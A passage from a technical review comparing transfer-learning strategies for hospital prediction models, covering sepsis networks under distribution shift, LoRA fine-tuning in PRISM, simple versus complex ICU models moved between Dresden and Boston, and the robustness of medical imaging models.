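| Transfer learning: retraining | Trained all the weights on target patients, starting from the source network |
| Target training | Trained a new network on target patients only |
| Supervised alignment | Trained on labelled patients from both databases, with an MMD or CORAL loss |
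| Fusion | Trained on the merged data |

With very few local patients, an imported network was often better than a new one trained locally. In Bern, a convolutional network trained on 5% of the local data (about 1,200 stays, with some 76 cases of sepsis) had an AUROC of 0.567, while the network imported from Boston had 0.676. The local network matched the imported one with 10% of the data and reached 0.748 with all of it, about 24,000 stays. In eICU, the local network was slightly better than the imported Swiss one even with 5% of the data, but 5% of eICU is about 5,000 stays.

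In the 2025 preprint *Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift*, the best strategy depended on the amount of target data. With up to 8,000 ICU stays, retraining ranked first and fusion second. Between 8,000 and 32,000, the two versions of supervised alignment ranked highest. Above 32,000, fusion had the best average AUROC, while target training did best on AUPRC adjusted for sepsis prevalence. Fine-tuning the final layers did significantly worse than retraining, alignment and fusion at every size.

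Alignment had only a very small lead in the middle range. The preprint reports average AUROCs of 0.720 for alignment with MMD, 0.719 for retraining and 0.712 for fusion. Alignment's advantage over fusion was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). The published paper reports gains of 3–8% over retraining and fine-tuning at moderate data volumes, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.001 from retraining. Alignment gave more consistent results across transfers and networks, which is useful to a hospital that can't try every option. However, the researchers tuned the alignment strength and kept the value with the best overall performance, which may have favoured alignment in the comparison.

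Retraining is also easier to arrange because it needs only the source hospital's model, while alignment and fusion need its patient records. If retraining is nearly as accurate as those methods, most hospitals have little reason to negotiate access to the records.

### Why fine-tuning worked for PRISM

In the sepsis study, Tranchellini and colleagues advise against routine fine-tuning, while PRISM gained more from fine-tuning than from anything else. Much of this conflict comes from different uses of the term. Tranchellini and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for training the final layers only. PRISM's LoRA adapters sit in every attention layer of its language model, so if the Stanford step updated them as the Boston training did, it changed the network throughout and was closer to what Tranchellini and colleagues call retraining. PRISM's 31,239 Stanford training visits also fall in the middle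 size range, where retraining the sepsis networks worked about as well as alignment. If PRISM's fine-tuning is treated as retraining, the two studies agree. Shafiq and colleagues did not test alignment or merged data, so PRISM's gain doesn't show that fine-tuning is better than either.

But training only a final layer worked well for Guo and colleagues, probably because of what the frozen layers had learned. The Stanford record model learned from the complete coded histories of 2.57 million patients, so its embeddings had to hold information useful for many purposes. The sepsis networks learned to predict one outcome from between about 1,500 and 4,600 cases, and their training didn't reward keeping information that didn't help with sepsis at the source. If a measurement mattered only at the target, the frozen layers may already have discarded it.

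In the sepsis comparison, retraining and fine-tuning also differed in their training settings, not only in the number of trainable weights. For retraining, the researchers lowered the learning rate and increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. They made neither change for fine-tuning, so some of retraining's advantage may come from these settings. They did not test adapters such as LoRA, which would have been the closest match to PRISM.

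### When local data are enough

An imported model may not be worth having if a hospital can train a simpler one. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with intensive-care records from a university hospital in Dresden and from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours from 28 routine features, such as heart rate and blood glucose. They ranged from logistic regression to gradient boosting and neural networks. Additive models, which give each measurement its own risk curve and add up the results, fell in between.

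The simpler models transferred better. When models for predicting death were moved from Boston to Dresden, AUROC fell by 0.061 for logistic regression and by 0.102 for the neural network. The simpler models also scored higher at the target hospital, which matters because a model can show a small drop just by starting with a low score. An additive model was the best imported model for predicting death in both directions, and logistic regression was the best for length of stay. Neither gradient boosting nor the neural network came first in any transfer. With only two hospitals, the study can't show how general this pattern is.

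Transfer could also be much harder in one direction than the other. For long stays, models moved from Boston to Dresden lost 0.150 to 0.201, while those moved from Dresden to Boston lost 0.008 to 0.089. The researchers think the two hospitals differ in what determines how long patients stay.

Bohlen and colleagues also examined what the models had learned. Heart rate had nearly the same relationship with death at both hospitals, but Boston models linked a lower oxygen concentration in the air patients breathed with more deaths, while Dresden models linked it with fewer. This is probably because Dresden recorded 21%, the concentration in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. Simple and complex models all learned these conflicting relationships, so the conflict doesn't explain why complex models lost more accuracy. The researchers suggest that complex models also learn subtler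 patterns specific to one hospital.

To find out when outside data help, the researchers trained models on growing samples of Dresden patients, with and without 55,832 Boston patients added. Once the Dresden sample passed a certain size, adding the Boston patients made predictions of death worse. The last column shows the estimated number of deaths in a sample of that size, based on Dresden's overall death rate of 5.7%.

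| Model | Dresden patients needed before Boston data stopped helping | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| Additive model | 1,250 | 71 |
| Gradient boosting | 4,250 | 242 |

More complex models needed more local patients before local data alone was enough. The sepsis study fits this pattern. It trained deep networks on hourly measurements, and supervised alignment, which also trains on source patients, still beat purely local training at 8,000 to 32,000 local stays.

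The Dresden thresholds apply to merging data, not to transfer learning. With 500 Dresden patients, the merged training set had more than 100 Boston patients for each local one, so the model mostly fitted the Boston data. Starting with a Boston model and continuing to train it in Dresden would give local patients more influence and might remain worthwhile with larger local samples, but Bohlen and colleagues did not test this. Shafiq and colleagues did not report how a simple model trained in Boston would have performed at Stanford, so it is unknown whether PRISM transferred better or worse than a simpler model.

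### Very few labels, and damaged images

Some hospitals have only a few labelled patients for a new task. For *CLIMB*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) assembled 4.51 million samples from 44 public datasets, covering scans, ECGs, EEGs, text and other data. They trained one encoder for each type of input on many tasks at once, then adapted the encoders to ten left-out datasets with 1, 8 or 32 labelled samples. This improved results by up to 29% for ultrasound and 23% for ECGs compared with starting from publicly available weights.

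Those are the best cases, and the left-out datasets include both new tasks and new sources of data, so the gains don't measure transfer between hospitals alone. In a multimodal test on MIMIC-IV, combining encoders that were each pretrained on a single data type improved predictions. A hospital could therefore reuse these encoders even if nobody has pretrained a model on its particular combination of data types. But MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital, and the combined model was not tested at another.

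Tuning with adapters may leave a model more sensitive to poor image quality than full fine-tuning does. Cui, Huang and colleagues (*MedFM-Robust*, May 2026) tuned two networks that outline structures in medical images, then damaged the test images with noise, blur and simulated artefacts such as reflections. The damage lowered the overlap between predicted and true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match, by an average of 0.048 in the networks tuned with LoRA adapters and 0.025 in those that were fully fine-tuned.

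Most of the difference came from SAM-Med2D, which lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under general kinds of damage such as noise and blur. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions also did worse on undamaged images, sometimes by a wide margin, so they may have been poorly tuned. In a separate test, MedGemma, the language model used in PRISM, located structures correctly in 65% of undamaged images and 22% of damaged ones after LoRA tuning. There was no fully fine-tuned version for comparison, so the drop can't be attributed to LoRA.

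Damaging an image also differs from changing hospital because the patients, labels and frequency of disease stay the same. The networks had no labelled examples of the damaged images, whereas a hospital that tunes a model on its own scans trains it on the conditions in which it will work. The experiment is more relevant to what happens after tuning, when the hospital buys a new scanner or a patient moves during a scan. Tuning PRISM at Stanford once with LoRA and once by updating all its weights, then testing both versions on later patients, would show whether LoRA also loses more accuracy on them.
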